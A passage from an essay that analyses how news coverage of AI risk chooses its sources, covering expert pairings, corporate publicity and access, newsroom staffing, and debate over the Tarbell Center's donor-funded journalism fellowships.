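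There also seems to be no controlled experiment on paired experts, although the false balance argument depends on what readers conclude from a pair. The Harvard event is only a rough substitute, because Kestin raised objections as a moderator and didn't defend a position. At the 2023 Munk Debate, where LeCun and Melanie Mitchell did defend one, the audience moved slightly the other way. A proper test would show some readers Hinton alone, some LeCun alone, some both, and a fourth group both men plus a survey of researchers. If the survey changed readers' idea of what most researchers think, editors could easily correct a misleading pairing by adding one, without dropping either man.

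### Publicity, access and staffing

Besides news values, another possible explanation for who appears in AI stories is that companies work hard to get their people quoted. The content analyses fit this well. In a quarter of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, everyone the reporter cited had a stake in the product. Publicity explains the cheerful executive much better than it explains Yudkowsky, though, since few company press officers would promote someone who wants their company closed. Publicity may also explain some of the executives' warnings, although AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026.

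Access probably matters most when companies are secretive. Only current and former employees can describe the mood inside Anthropic, so a reporter needs either the company's permission or somebody who has left. This favours executives and defectors over outside researchers, who may understand the technology equally well but have no exclusive information. During the OpenAI crisis, investors who knew little became important sources because the directors who knew more wouldn't talk. None of the content analyses measured access, so how much it contributes to the choice of sources is unknown.

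Thin staffing is also a plausible explanation, but it is harder to demonstrate. A reporter who covers AI every day can call a company's claim exaggerated without finding an expert to do so. The *Times* reporters who added their own criticism may have been better informed than reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, but it is equally possible that they added it because their paper is less business-minded. Comparing specialists with general reporters at the same outlet would be a fairer test.

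### The Tarbell Center's money

Philanthropists now pay for some AI reporting, partly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which launched in 2022 and places fellows in newsrooms. This has made staffing political, because the fellows' salaries come from funders with views about AI. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the center's funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and a fund connected with effective altruism. Several of these also pay for work on AI safety.

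Transformer, the center's publication, discloses in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and says that funders have no part in its editorial decisions. Cillian Crosson, who runs the center, told the Washington Examiner for its article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that the center keeps "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". The center also says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, not for their opinions.

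Its critics think these promises don't address the problem. The basic charge is in the headline of Semafor's article, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. The partisan newsletter The Dossier is harsher. Its article *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* complains that money linked to Dustin Moskovitz supports the think tanks that draft AI rules, the groups that lobby for those rules and the journalists who report on both. It also complains that the disclosures are easy to overlook.

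The best example comes from the *Examiner*. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. NBC disclosed the connection, so readers could judge the story for themselves, and nothing in the *Examiner*'s account shows that the story was wrong or that a donor asked for it. But a donor can affect the news without editing stories, because paying for more reporters on one subject produces more stories about it. Those reporters may also already know the donor's other grantees and call them first.

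However, philanthropy doesn't explain the older patterns well. Industry sources were prominent in British coverage four years before the center existed, and Yudkowsky's essay reached the White House briefing room when the center was about a year old. If the center's money has changed coverage since then, the fellows' stories should differ from those of other reporters at the same outlets. Researchers could count whom each group quotes, how often they mention extinction and how often they criticise the center's donors.
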